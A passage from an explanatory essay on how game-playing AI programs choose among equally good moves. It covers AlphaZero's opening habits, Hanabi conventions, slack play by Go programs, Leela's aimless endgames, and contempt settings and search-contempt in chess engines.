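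All of this is a possible explanation of the table, not a finding of McGrath and colleagues. To test it, a researcher could have runs 1 and 2 each play Black in both defences against the same third program. If each run scored better with the defence it prefers, practice would have made that defence the better choice for it. If each scored equally well with both, the preference would come from habit or from small errors in the value estimates.

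### Ten players in one network

The closest thing to such a test comes from Zahavy and colleagues, who set out to make AlphaZero's play more varied. They trained a team of ten players inside a single network, with an extra input that tells the network which player it is. Player 0 receives the usual reward for the result of the game. For the other nine, the reward is

r = (1 - w) · r_d + w · r_e

where r_e is the result of the game, r_d is a reward for differing from the rest of the team, and w is the weight on winning.

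To calculate r_d, the training process tracks how often each player has each piece on each square, along with its castling rights, and finds the teammate with the most similar averages. It then rewards the player for positions that set the two apart, and multiplies that reward by 1 - (d/ℓ)³, where d is the current distance between the two players and ℓ is a target distance. The multiplier is 0.875 at half the target distance and 0 at the target, so there the player trains only to win. At one and a half times the target it is about -2.4, which draws the players back together.

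The players are thus explicitly rewarded for being different, much as animated characters are given style rewards for lifelike movement. But the reward doesn't specify what the differences should be, and the players diverged in ways that a chess player would recognise. Player 5 tends to advance the pawn in front of its kingside knight by one square and put a bishop behind it, while most of the others advance their pawns towards the centre. Player 3 castles late and occasionally on the queenside. In eight popular openings, the players chose different moves, all of which grandmasters also play.

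The ten players still agreed more often than not. Across 3,233 opening positions, they chose an average of 2.45 different moves when each ran 400 simulations, the number used in training. With 100,000 simulations, the average fell to 1.65, as one would expect if longer searches overrule preferences that make little difference to value. However, the average was only 1.26 with a single simulation, so the players mostly shared the network's priors, and the differences emerged during search. Zahavy and colleagues suggest that the diversity may be tuned to the search length used in training, or that players of medium strength vary the most.

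To measure strength, they played each member of the team against an ordinary AlphaZero trained on the same number of games as the whole team. The matches began from 74 openings that Sadler picked because they give one side a large advantage, which makes draws less common. Player 0 scored 54.25%, a lead of about 30 Elo points, even though it shared the training budget with nine others. The team scored 57.18%, a lead of about 50 points.

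For each game, the researchers chose the player on the team with the best record from the same opening in the other games, with a small allowance for chance. The team's 50-point figure therefore measures the gain from choosing players when their past results in that opening against that opponent are already known. It is not the rating of a program that could play from any position.

Choosing a player for each opening helped because player 0, the best overall, was not the best in any single opening. It was strong in one line of the Benoni, for instance, but weak by the team's standards in the Blumenfeld. Players of similar strength can thus be good at different openings, as the practice account requires. This supports that account only indirectly, because nine of the ten players were rewarded for being different, and nobody has shown that a player's skill in an opening made it choose that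 opening.

Ordinary runs also differ in what they can do. Zahavy and colleagues treated three AlphaZero runs with different seeds as a team, and the team solved more chess puzzles than the first run alone. The team's extra attempts would tend to raise its score, but in a separate comparison, a varied team did better than the strongest player even when both had the same number of attempts.

Zahavy and colleagues attribute an agent's choice among near-optimal solutions to limits including its memory and computing power. Those two limits can't explain why McGrath and colleagues' four runs answered the Ruy Lopez differently, since all four had the same network design and the same amount of training. That leaves their starting parameters and the games they happened to play. The limits still matter, because an agent that could work out the exact value of both replies wouldn't need its experience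 of either.

### Conventions in Hanabi

A chess program loses little by favouring an unusual move among equally good ones, but in a cooperative game an arbitrary habit can ruin the result if the partner doesn't share it.

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a game of ten levers. Two players who can't communicate each pull one, and both receive 1 point if they pull the same one. Two copies of an agent trained together can settle on any lever and score 1 every time, while players who haven't trained together and pull at random score 0.1 on average. If one lever is worth only 0.9, such players should both pull it, because it is the only lever that stands out and choosing at random among the other nine scores only 0.11 on average. In the paper's experiment, agents trained by self-play always settled on a lever worth 1 instead,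 and failed when paired with agents from other runs.

Researchers usually study the problem with Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. Together they build five stacks, one for each colour, in order from 1 to 5, for a maximum of 25 points. The team has only three lives and loses one for each misplayed card. A player can use a turn to give a hint, which points out all of a partner's cards of one colour or rank. Hints are scarce, so good teams give them extra meanings. In an example from *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023), a hint of "blue" could mean that the partner should play the first card from the left.

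The five colours play identical roles in the rules, so a code that gives each colour its own meaning has 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 versions. Before agents learn such a code, all the versions are worth the same number of points, and self-play training settles on one of them. In one of Hu and colleagues' pairings, the first agent used a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", but its partner interpreted the hint as "play your second card".

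The table compares agents' scores when paired with copies of themselves and when paired with agents from other runs of the same method. The last three rows come from *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026).

| Training method | With itself | With other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play, four network designs (Hu and colleagues) | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play, one selected agent, runs differing only in seed (Hu and colleagues) | 23.99 | 20.99 |
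| Other-Play with an extra prediction task (Hu and colleagues) | 24.06 | 22.07 |
| IPPO, a standard form of self-play (Chirra and colleagues) | 24.53 | 15.63 |
| IPPO with a strong bonus for randomness (Chirra and colleagues) | 24.48 | 24.43 |
| Off-belief learning (Chirra and colleagues) | 24.12 | 23.76 |

The drop from 23.97 to 2.52 can't be attributed to the seed alone, because those twelve agents also differed in network design. The agent in the second row, whose partners differed from it only in seed, lost just three points, but Hu and colleagues had selected it because it did well with other runs. IPPO gives cleaner evidence of the seed's effect, with a loss of about nine points between runs, though there were only four runs. IPPO is a policy-gradient method, and such methods can also amplify a preference that arises by chance. How badly agents from separate runs play together evidently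 depends a good deal on how they learn.

Other-Play, the method Hu and colleagues proposed, makes private colour codes useless during training by shuffling the names of the colours separately for each player in every game, so one player's blue may be the other's red. Codes that treat all colours alike can still survive training. One agent learned to use a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", and it was the worst partner in its group. *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) reports that in three-player games, agents trained by Other-Play scored 23.98 points with themselves but 17.36 with agents from other training runs. That paper's method instead restricts how an agent may interpret its partner's earlier actions, and it narrowed the gap considerably.

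Hu and colleagues also asked 20 members of a board game club to play one game with an Other-Play agent and one with an agent trained by ordinary self-play. They averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. Other-Play did better in 15 of the 20 comparisons and tied in two. The trial was small, but it suggests that some of the trouble people have with self-play agents comes from arbitrary codes rather than a lack of skill.

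Agents that play well with agents from other training runs may still play badly with other partners. In Chirra and colleagues' tests, the IPPO agents with a bonus for randomness scored almost as well with one another as with themselves, but only 4.41 with a program that follows conventions popular among human players. Chirra and colleagues then had language models write Hanabi programs. Programs by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 14.87 with the same partner, and 20.25 when the model had received a written description of the conventions. Two copies of the partner program score 21.05 together. From a few pages of text, the model learned which of many good sets of conventions the partner would use, which the agents could not learn through self-play.

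The reward in Hanabi leaves open which code a pair of players will adopt as a convention. Once one player relies on a code, the other loses points by departing from it, so the reward favours keeping to the code as a means to a higher score. The choice of code is then still open to the pair together, but not to either player alone. The Ruy Lopez is different because a chess player doesn't need the opponent to expect a move. Run 1 could switch to the Berlin and lose only the benefit of practice.

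### Picking and choosing

So far "preference" has meant a consistent tendency, but philosophers often use the word more strictly. In "Picking and Choosing" (1977), Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser distinguished two ways of selecting something. Sunstein explains in *Picking vs. Choosing* that people choose when they have reasons, so differences in their preferences determine what they take. They pick when they are indifferent between the alternatives. Ullmann-Margalit's standard example is a shopper facing a row of Campbell's soup cans, who has a reason to take a can but no reason to take one rather than another.

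In these terms, an AlphaZero run that gives both replies to the Ruy Lopez the same value is picking between them rather than choosing. Its priors are what Stone (2011), in *The Concept of Picking*, calls a causal process unrelated to reasons, which takes over when reasons fail to single out one option. The run would still be picking if one move were slightly better but its search couldn't detect the difference. Ullmann-Margalit and Morgenbesser likewise allowed for picking when the person can't see how the alternatives differ, or when comparing them would take too much trouble.

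A habit of picking the same option may not be a preference, and one way to tell is to ask what the agent would give up to keep to it. Someone who always takes the leftmost can of soup would presumably take another if the leftmost cost a cent more, whereas someone who prefers tomato soup to mushroom will pay something extra for it.

AlphaZero's habits can outweigh a small difference in expected score. In run 1, the priors were 89.2% for 3...a6 and 5.5% for 3...Nf6. Without the noise that AlphaZero uses only in training, Grill and colleagues' formula implies that a search of 800 simulations with C at 1 would favor 3...a6 until 3...Nf6 looked better by about 0.06, or three percentage points of expected score, which is a substantial margin for a habit. With 80,000 simulations, the margin falls to about 0.006. Run 1's preference for 3...a6 is like a first guess in that it weakens as the search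 gets longer, whereas a person who prefers tomato soup doesn't normally stop preferring it after thinking for longer.

The argument changes if practice has made the agent from run 1 better at playing 3...a6. The agent would then score more points with that move, and a longer search wouldn't remove the advantage, so it would have a reason to play the move and would be choosing it rather than picking it. But that reason would exist only because of earlier picks, just as a Hanabi player has a reason to follow a code that the pair adopted by accident. The same move can therefore be a pick early in training and a choice later.

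Ullmann-Margalit and Morgenbesser thought that picking might underlie what people are. In a later essay, *Opting*, Ullmann-Margalit separately discussed big decisions that transform the person who makes them. An early lean towards 3...a6 resembles both picking and these big decisions. It is as trivial as taking one soup can rather than another, but it may help determine which positions the program will later play well, and so which moves it will have reason to choose.

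## How agents play when the result is already decided

A program answering the Ruy Lopez has two good moves, one of which may turn out to be slightly better. Late in a one-sided game it often has many more, because almost any sensible move wins. In such positions, strong programs rewarded only for the result give away points or pieces for nothing and take far longer to win than they need to.

### Saturation

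AlphaZero's value estimate can't rise above 1, which represents a certain win. In a very good position, the estimates for all the sensible moves are just below 1. In this situation, known as saturation, the moves still differ in other ways, but their expected rewards are either equal or too close for the program to tell apart.

Morandin, Amato and colleagues (2019), in *SAI*, show how this happens in Go, where players score points for their stones and the territory they surround, and the higher score wins. Their program, SAI, estimates the chance of winning from the expected lead L:

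P(win) = 1 / (1 + exp(-βL))

β is larger when the lead is more certain. If β is 0.5 and the scores are level, the chance of winning is 50%, and giving up one point lowers it to 37.8%. With the same β and a 10-point lead, the chance is 99.3%, and giving up one point lowers it only to 98.9%. The point therefore changes the chance of winning about 28 times as much in the level game. Morandin and colleagues compare this to the vanishing gradient, a problem in training neural networks where the signal becomes too weak to guide learning.

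Estimation errors are often much larger than such differences. *On the Road to Perfection?* (Haque, Wei and Müller, 2022) describes an ending in which Leela's network valued the position at 0.91 after a king move that only drew and at 0.85 after one that won. The search needed about 12,000 simulations to find a winning move. If estimates can be wrong by this much, a difference of 0.004 between two winning moves means very little.

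When the result is already decided, something else has to determine the agent's move. If the estimated values of the moves are equal, the search follows the priors. If the estimates differ slightly by mistake, that error may determine the choice, as can random noise if the program uses any.

The priors may also be less reliable in decided positions, because AlphaZero resigned hopeless training games and its network was therefore trained on fewer examples of how to finish them. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2020) describes KataGo, an open-source Go program that learns much as AlphaZero does but plays its training games to the end.

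Saturation also occurs when every move looks almost certain to lose. Programs of AlphaZero's type then "begin to behave extremely poorly", according to Jane Street, the trading firm where Wu developed KataGo. They can lose games that a weaker opponent's mistake might still have let them win. The moves look equally bad only because the program learned from opponents as strong as itself.

### Points given away in Go

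AlphaGo, the Go program that DeepMind developed before AlphaZero, was known for slack play when it was ahead. The professional player Michael Redmond reviewed games that it played against itself. He often found that the winning side led by 1.5 or 2.5 points with 20 moves to go but won by only half a point, the smallest possible margin.

Some of this could be caution. Suppose that keeping the whole lead carries a 1% risk of losing, and that a simpler move gives up a point but reduces the risk to 0.2%. The simpler move has the higher expected reward, 0.996 against 0.98, so a program that plays it is protecting its win. Redmond thought instead that AlphaGo was indifferent, because its objective was to win and the win was already certain. Giving away points apparently didn't make the win any safer, which supports him. Still, an observer can't be sure which continuations AlphaGo's search had found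 dangerous.

Indifference could also explain why the margin so often shrank to half a point. A careless move can lose points but can't gain more than the best move would, so an indifferent player's lead only shrinks against good defence. Suppose the leader is 2.5 points ahead with ten moves left, and each move has a 25% chance of giving up a point. The lead will fall to half a point in about 76% of games. It stops shrinking there because giving up another point would lose the game, so the reward again favours some moves over others. Someone who saw only the final scores might mistake this indifference for a preference for narrow wins.

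Giving points away is slightly risky, since a lead protects against later mistakes. Older Go programs that evaluated positions by playing random games to the end sometimes gave away points until they lost. Modern programs make mistakes in close endings too. *Analysing KATAGO* (Husna and Müller, 2025) tested KataGo against a program that solves certain Go endings exactly, starting from positions that KataGo could win by half a point. KataGo won 90.8% of the games. The positions came from composed puzzles, which are harder than most real endings, but a spare point or two would have helped. Slack play is therefore at best nearly as good as keeping the points, and a program that makes mistakes has some reason to avoid it.

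### Leela's aimless endings

A chess program can waste time and pieces in a won game, though chess has no margin of victory to give up. Leela did this so often in won endgames that users called it "trolling". In *Leela (lack of) endgame technique?*, Brausch (2020) posted an extreme case, a game against Stockfish 11 that he considered won for Leela from move 40.

By move 128, Stockfish had found a forced mate in seven for Leela. Leela instead moved its king and knight around aimlessly, promoted a pawn to a rook rather than a queen on move 135, and on move 143 left its knight where Black's king could take it. Leela then had a king and rook against a bare king, a textbook ending that takes at most 16 moves. It took 49, and gave mate three half-moves before Stockfish could have claimed a draw under the 50-move rule.

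Leela's evaluation fell from 92 pawns when it promoted to 41 pawns when it lost the knight, but the pawn scale exaggerates the change. The next version of the program, which Leela Chess Zero announced that month, converts a value estimate q into centipawns with the formula 90 × tan(1.564q). On that scale, 92 pawns is a value of 0.998 and 41 pawns is 0.991, a difference of less than half a percentage point of expected score. As the 50-move limit approached, the evaluation fell to about 7 pawns, or 0.92. Moves that made progress were now worth noticeably more than moves that didn't, and Leela finished the game efficiently.

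The cause may lie more in the search than in the network. One user in the 2020 part of the same thread recalled that a version of Komodo with Monte Carlo tree search had played the same way. Komodo's developers reportedly blamed the combination of that search with endgame tablebases, which are databases of solved positions. This account is second-hand but plausible. If a tablebase records only that a position is won, every winning move has a value of exactly 1, and even a perfect evaluation gives no reason to prefer the quicker win.

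Haque and colleagues used tablebases to measure how well a 2021 version of Leela played endings. They counted a move as a mistake only if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss. With 400 simulations per move, the strong network made no mistakes in 54,031 three-piece positions, such as king and rook against king. It made 714 mistakes in about 20.6 million four-piece positions, roughly one in 29,000.

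Leela could therefore play these endings almost perfectly by this standard and still make no progress toward mate, since a move that doubled the distance to mate counted as correct. A program might even preserve the win on every move and still draw under the 50-move rule. Haque and colleagues left open how often this would happen. They tested each position separately, so they couldn't detect aimlessness, which appears only over a series of moves.

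### What the remedies add

The simplest way to make an agent hurry is to discount later rewards, but this also changes choices between options that were not equally good. Suppose the discount factor is 0.99 per move, and the agent must choose between a certain win in 40 moves and an 80% chance of winning in 10 moves, with a draw otherwise. The certain win is worth 0.67 and the gamble 0.8 × 0.90 = 0.72, so the agent prefers the gamble.

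A discount factor closer to 1 avoids this. With 0.9999, the certain win in 40 moves is worth 0.996 and the gamble about 0.80. But a certain win in 10 moves is then worth 0.999, only 0.003 more, and estimation errors can easily hide such a small difference. A discount strong enough to make the agent reliably choose the faster win is likely to also affect its choices between moves that differ in their chance of winning.

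KataGo adds a term for the score. If x is the final lead, its search maximises

u = sign(x) + c · (2/π) · arctan((x - x₀) / b)

- sign(x) is 1 for a win and -1 for a loss.
- c sets the weight of the score. It was 0.5 for the first two days of KataGo's main training run and 0.4 after that.
- x₀ is the lead that the network expects at the start of the search.
- b is the width of the board, 19 in a standard game.

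With c at 0.4, finishing one point below the expected lead lowers utility by about 0.013. A fall of one percentage point in the chance of winning lowers it by 0.02, so near the expected score KataGo will give up about two thirds of a percentage point in its chance of winning to gain a point. Because the curve flattens, finishing 20 points above the expected lead adds only 0.21, about 15 times as much as one point, so KataGo has little incentive to take large risks for a huge win.

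Wu added the term to make KataGo more useful for analysing human games and for games with a handicap. It makes the margin part of the program's objective, much as the style reward made style part of the objective for animated characters. Passing and playing on can still lead to the same score, and in those cases KataGo has a tiny built-in bias towards passing, which ends the game sooner.

When SAI is ahead, it can instead evaluate moves as if its opponent had been given extra points. With a 10-point lead and the full adjustment, it treats the game as level, so in the earlier example each point again changes the estimated chance of winning by about 12 percentage points. The full adjustment makes SAI try to win as many points as it can. But large adjustments weakened its play during training, and Morandin and colleagues mostly used a small one or none.

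In *KataGo*, a discussion among Leela's users, Smith (2021) called Leela's trolling the chess equivalent of slack play in Go and wrote that KataGo does not have this problem. He suggested rewarding Leela more for quick wins or for wins with more material. Another user objected that territory decides a game of Go, but a chess player can have more material and still lose. A reward for material could therefore teach a chess program to keep pieces when it should give them up.

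Smith's claim about KataGo also seems too strong. Husna and Müller tested a more recent version on 345 endings in which their solver could identify the most valuable move. With 100 simulations, KataGo always chose a move that kept the best result, but it chose the most valuable move only 73.8% of the time. Its other choices were therefore slack only in a mild sense. The score term evidently did not determine every choice among good moves.

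Leela's remedy was the moves-left estimate, which lets the search add a bonus for moves that shorten a won game or prolong a lost one. By default, the bonus is at most 0.03 and applies only when the value estimate is above 0.80 or below -0.80, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Engine parameters*. In one of its championship finals, Leela used a bonus of 0.0027 for each move saved. At that setting, shortening a nearly certain win by 10 moves adds 0.027, equivalent to about 1.4 percentage points of expected score, so Leela may choose a quicker win over a slightly safer one.

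The bonus acts during the search and leaves the reward for winning unchanged. According to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of lc0*, version 0.30 raised the default threshold from 0 to 0.8 and made the bonus come in gradually. NewReleases' *github LeelaChessZero/lc0 v0.32.1* lists a correction to the moves-left prediction, so the feature is still in use. Another option, off by default, would restrict Leela to the winning moves that a tablebase ranks as quickest to the next capture or pawn move.

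These settings should make current versions wander less, but they are only indirect evidence of how a program plays. In the discussion that Smith started, one user regretted that the Leela project lacked the experiments to tell whether the moves-left prediction had helped. A simple test would be to count the moves Leela takes to win solved endings, with the bonus on and off, and compare both counts with the shortest possible win.

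### A leftover or a leaning

AlphaGo's narrow wins and Leela's long endings were regular enough for observers to predict them. But a regular outcome can be a side effect of how a program chooses its moves, rather than something the program is disposed to bring about. A Go program that values half-point and ten-point wins equally will still drift towards half-point wins. A program with a disposition towards narrow wins would steer towards them from different positions and by different moves.

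Brausch's game fits indifference on Leela's part better than any obvious preference, though one game can't settle the matter. The efficient finish alone doesn't show indifference, because a program that liked long games would also have hurried at the last moment to avoid a draw, which would have lowered its reward. But such a program would have put off captures and pawn moves for as long as the 50-move rule allowed, and until the final ending Leela never went more than 18 moves without one. Nor did Leela consistently prefer rooks to queens, since it had promoted a pawn to a queen on move 122, and Stockfish's bishop captured that queen at once.

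Changing the search settings would be a better test. Researchers could take endings with known results, switch off the moves-left bonus and compare only moves that keep the win, so that differences in skill don't interfere. If Leela's choice keeps changing as the number of simulations rises, small errors in the estimates are probably deciding it. Husna and Müller saw similar instability in one Go puzzle, where KataGo suggested three different moves in different searches. All three were losing moves, so KataGo was making errors rather than choosing between equally good moves, but the example shows how much a choice can depend on the length of the search.

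A choice that persists after a longer search may still come from the priors, because even a long search follows them when two moves have exactly the same value. Version 0.32 of Leela can help test for this by running the same network with different search methods. One method uses only the policy, and another picks the move with the best value estimate. A habit that appears under the first and disappears under the second comes from the priors. Such a habit may be consistent enough to count as a stylistic disposition, but it could be a preference for a particular move rather than for anything the move achieves.

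To find out whether the program favors a particular outcome, researchers could change which moves lead to it. In Go, they could give the leader ten extra points. A program that favored half-point wins would then give away more points to return to that margin, while an indifferent one would give away about as many as before and win by roughly ten points more.

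## Contempt: how a program treats draws

Chess programmers can decide how their programs treat draws through a setting called contempt, which makes a program avoid or seek draws, usually depending on how strong the opponent is. By contrast, nobody decided that AlphaGo should win by half a point or that Leela should play aimlessly in won endings.

### What a draw is worth

AlphaZero's reward puts a draw halfway between a loss and a win, so if a loss scores 0 and a win scores 1, a draw scores 0.5. Suppose a program can choose between a quiet position, which it wins 10% of the time, draws 85% and loses 5%, and a sharp one, which it wins 40% of the time, draws 25% and loses 35%. The quiet position has an expected score of 0.10 + 0.85 / 2 = 0.525, and the sharp one 0.40 + 0.25 / 2 = 0.525. The reward therefore favors neither position, although the program will lose seven times as often from the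 sharp one.

A small change in the value of a draw breaks the tie:

| A draw counts as | Quiet position | Sharp position |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.525 | 0.525 |
| 0.6 | 0.61 | 0.55 |

If W and D are the chances of a win and a draw, and d is the value of a draw, each position scores W + d · D. The value of d determines how much risk the program will take to avoid a draw. If d is 0.4, the program will give up a certain draw for a gamble with at least a 40% chance of winning and otherwise a loss. If d is 0.6, the chance of winning must be at least 60%.

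Changing d also affects choices that were not tied. If a draw counts as 0.4 and the chance of a draw in the sharp position stays at 25%, the program still prefers that position until its chance of winning there falls from 40% to 34%. The true expected score is then 0.465, which is 0.06 below that of the quiet position, or about 42 Elo points. The most expected score a program will give up is the change in d multiplied by the difference between the two draw rates, here 0.1 × 0.6, so the same setting can lower the expected score a lot in some positions and not at all in others.

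*Proof Number Based Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2023) measured how contempt affects playing strength in Awari, a board game in which players sow and capture seeds. When the program's search proved that a draw was available, the program took it if its estimate for the position was below a threshold, called the contempt factor, on a scale from -1 for a loss to 1 for a win. In two versions of the program, a threshold of about 0 worked best and raised scores by 3.6 to 6.3% compared with not using this rule. A threshold of 0 means taking the draw whenever the estimate is worse than a draw, which maximizes expected reward by that estimate.

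The rules sometimes make a draw worth less than half a win. In Armageddon, a tie-break format, a draw counts as a win for Black, so White has to win. A preference for sharp positions then earns White more reward, so an observer can explain it without assuming that White likes risk.

### Stockfish's contempt, from 2012 to 2021

Costalba (2012) added a first version of contempt to Stockfish, which he called "very crude and very basic" in his note on the change, archived by NextChessMove as *Dev Builds » 20121005-0628*. When the search reached a draw by repetition or under the 50-move rule, it returned a negative score instead of zero. With contempt at 20 centipawns, for example, Stockfish would play on in a position it rated at -0.15 rather than repeat moves. The default setting was zero.

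This method affects only the draws that the search reaches. A lifeless ending that will be drawn in 40 moves and a tense middlegame can both be evaluated at 0.00, and the penalty does not distinguish them.

The strongest programs in a 2017 tournament avoided such endings, and when slightly worse they kept the game complicated rather than simplify to a draw. Nicolet (2017), in *Dev Builds » 20171205-0625*, gave Stockfish a new method with the same aim. In *Stockfish no longer has contempt* (Birchfield et al., 2021), a forum user called syzygy explained how it worked. Stockfish's handwritten formula calculated one score for the middlegame and one for the endgame, and mixed them according to how many pieces remained. Contempt added twice as much to the middlegame score as to the endgame score. With 24 centipawns of contempt, a level middlegame scored about +0.24, a level ending half that or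 less, and a draw by repetition 0. Exchanging pieces in a level position therefore lowered Stockfish's evaluation.

The bonus is based on the idea that a stronger player's advantage is worth more while many pieces remain, because the opponent has more chances to go wrong. This was correct against weak opponents. Over 20,000 games against Stockfish 7, the existing version led by 121 Elo points and the new one, with contempt at 40, led by 154, a rise in expected score from about 67% to about 71%. Against Stockfish 7, then, reward determined the choice between simple and complicated positions, favouring complicated ones as a means of winning.

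Against equal opponents, the developers had more freedom. Nicolet (2018), in *Dev Builds » 20180123-1326*, reported that contempt of 10, 15 and 20 all passed a test against the existing version, while 25 failed. He made 20 the default as a compromise between risk and safety, after a discussion with 180 entries. That November, Vizvezdenec (2018), in *Dev Builds » 20181119-0847*, raised the default from 21 to 24 and stated a rule: use the highest contempt that doesn't make Stockfish weaker than it is with contempt 0. The note also gives the results of 40,000 games against Stockfish 9 at each setting:

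| Contempt | Wins | Draws | Losses | Lead in Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 9,487 | 26,932 | 3,581 | 51.7 |
| 24 | 9,759 | 26,448 | 3,793 | 52.2 |

Raising contempt by three centipawns led to 484 fewer draws, 272 more wins and 212 more losses. Chance alone would typically change the number of draws by about 130, so the drop is probably real. The difference in Elo is well within the margin of error of about 2 points either way. These matches are about as close as actual play comes to the choice between the quiet position and the sharp one.

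Vizvezdenec's rule was to pick the highest contempt setting that passed the tests. The January tests were designed to reject a setting that lost 3 Elo points, which is less than half a percentage point of expected score. The settings that passed were therefore nearly equal in strength, and people chose among them. Vizvezdenec gave two reasons for choosing the highest one, to lead the rating lists and to get more interesting middlegames. The first is partly a matter of reward, since a program at the top of a rating list mostly plays weaker ones, but the second is a preference about how Stockfish should play. Choosing the highest setting also makes it more likely that the setting slightly weakens the program, by too little for the tests to detect.

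After the change to neural evaluation, the developers "tried quite hard" to make the contempt setting work with the network but failed, and Nicolet (2021) removed it in *Dev Builds » 20210621-2058*. The removal passed tests for lost strength. Nicolet kept the part of the old mechanism that changes during the search and renamed it "trend".

The network may not have been the real obstacle to contempt. Syzygy first argued that it was, because a network doesn't produce separate middlegame and endgame scores, but then conceded that a programmer could add a bonus that shrinks as pieces leave the board. Komodo Dragon, a rival program that also uses a network, still had working contempt. Birchfield had never understood why Stockfish had it, since it inflated the evaluation by 24 centipawns and users of some chess sites couldn't turn it off. The setting was meant to influence how Stockfish plays,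 but it also changed the evaluations people got of their own games.

### From draw values to the opponent's rating

Leela's developers also began by changing the value of a draw. Their network had predicted separate chances of a win, a draw and a loss (WDL) since 2019, so they could apply W + d · D directly. In March 2020 they added a setting for this, the draw score, and they trained one test network only on Armageddon games. According to Leela Chess Zero's *The Lc0 v0.30.0 WDL rescale/contempt implementation*, the draw score had little effect on Leela's choice of openings, and in Armageddon games between strong programs White had too small a chance of winning.

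A likely reason is that good opening moves have similar draw rates. If one move leads to a draw 58% of the time and another 55%, counting a draw as 0.4 instead of 0.5 changes the difference between their expected scores by only 0.003.

In July 2023 the developers introduced WDL contempt, which keeps a draw worth half a win but adjusts the predicted chances of a win, draw and loss. The user enters a rating and the rating gap between the two players. Suppose that, for a much weaker opponent, the adjustment changes the quiet position's chances to 11% wins, 85% draws and 4% losses, and the sharp position's to 54%, 23% and 23%. The expected scores are now 0.535 and 0.655, so the program picks the sharp position, as it would with a draw at 0.4. Because the adjustment doesn't change the priors, it takes full effect only when Leela searches at least 10,000 positions per move.

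In *Getting Leela to analyse and play in the style you want!*, Sadler (2024) used the setting to look for openings. He set Leela's rating to about 2700 and its opponent's 400 points lower, and started it from the Slav, a popular defence. After a long search, Leela headed for the related Semi-Slav and played 5.g4, which offers Black a pawn and exposes White's own kingside. Sadler had Stockfish and Komodo play out this position, and they mostly tried to get back to equality. Leela, with the same contempt setting, kept the tension and won all three games against Sadler, a grandmaster considerably stronger than the opponent in its settings.

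Three games played for entertainment don't show that 5.g4 is a good idea, and Sadler admits that in the third he passed over the move he suspected was best because it would have made a duller video. But from the same position, Stockfish and Komodo played as if the sacrifice were a problem to fix.

The opening Leela picks depends on the network as well as the rating gap. Sadler explains the settings in a companion article, and readers report their own results below it. One reader entered Sadler's settings but got the highest weight, 52%, for more ordinary fifth moves and only 44.2% for 5.g4. Another got the expected result after switching to the network Sadler had used. A third lowered Leela's own rating to between 1800 and 2200 and saw it move its king to the third rank in the opening. Sadler thought the setting was unreliable at such low ratings. He also mentions negative contempt, which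 makes Leela look for solid lines against a stronger opponent.

### Playing without a queen

In odds chess, the stronger player starts the game with a piece missing. Against a perfect opponent, a program that starts without its queen will lose whatever it plays, so all its moves are worth -1 and the reward doesn't determine which one it chooses. One move can be better than another only because of the mistakes the program expects its opponent to make.

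WDL contempt alone made Leela a dangerous odds player, but top grandmasters could handle it. In March 2024, it played ten fast games without a knight against the grandmaster David Navara and lost 7-3. Sadler (2024), in *GM David Navara*, reports that Navara prepared by playing through more than 250 of Leela's games. He then exchanged queens when he could and kept the positions simple, which contempt is supposed to prevent.

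Volunteers then began to train networks for odds chess. They started from an existing strong network and produced between 100,000 and 500,000 games in which a Leela network, a piece down, played a network trained on human games. Kaufman, a grandmaster who tunes the programs and runs them on his home computers, gives these figures in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*. A developer adds in the same thread that the two sides never swapped colours, so the new network learned odds play for one colour and human play for the other, in effect acquiring a built-in assumption about its opponent.

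*Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) reports that one of these networks beat the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman at knight odds, with 14 wins, 2 losses and 2 draws. The match was unofficial and the opponent was different, but Lenderman had 15 minutes for each game, while Navara had five or fewer, and more time normally helps the human.

The odds programs still played worse if they searched too much. A long search finds strong replies that a human would miss, so the program stops playing tricky moves and plays like an ordinary engine a queen down. *Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) dealt with this by limiting how well the opponent plays inside the search. The search treats the program's own moves as usual. At each position where the opponent is to move, it runs normally for a fixed number of visits. After that, it picks the opponent's replies at random, in proportion to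 the visits each reply received during those first visits, however good or bad the replies turn out to be.

amjshl's *Search-contempt implementation of Leela Chess Zero* gives a limit of 28 visits for queen odds. Suppose that after 28 visits, a natural reply has received 21 and a refutation 7, and that the natural reply is worth 0.6 to the program and the refutation -0.8. An ordinary search would shift its later visits to the refutation and value the trick at close to -0.8. Search-contempt keeps the shares of visits at three quarters and one quarter, which gives the trick a value of 0.75 × 0.6 - 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.25, so the program goes ahead with it.

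Joshi tested both kinds of search at queen odds against the same opponent:

| Positions searched per move | Ordinary search | Search-contempt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23.43% | 36.76% |
| 800 | 35.25% | 57.81% |
| 20,000 | 25.40% | 81.73% |

The figures are win percentages. Ordinary search got worse beyond 800 positions, while search-contempt kept improving. It raised the odds programs' ratings against humans online by about 150 points. *Major upgrade to Leela Odds Bots* (Kaufman, 2025) announced it in February 2025. The Spectator reported that Leela beat Hikaru Nakamura, then ranked second in the world, 14-2 that spring in blitz games at knight odds. *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (Kaufman) reports that Leela also beat him 9.5-4.5 at rook odds, partly because of better hardware.

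Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a public challenge with a larger handicap, in which Leela gave up its queen for a knight and played more than 400 blitz games against masters and grandmasters at the slower of two time limits. Only Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's best blitz players, outscored Leela at that speed, by 20 to 14. Other players found it fairly easy to draw, because Leela generally allowed a repetition of moves when it was still far behind.

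### Values and beliefs

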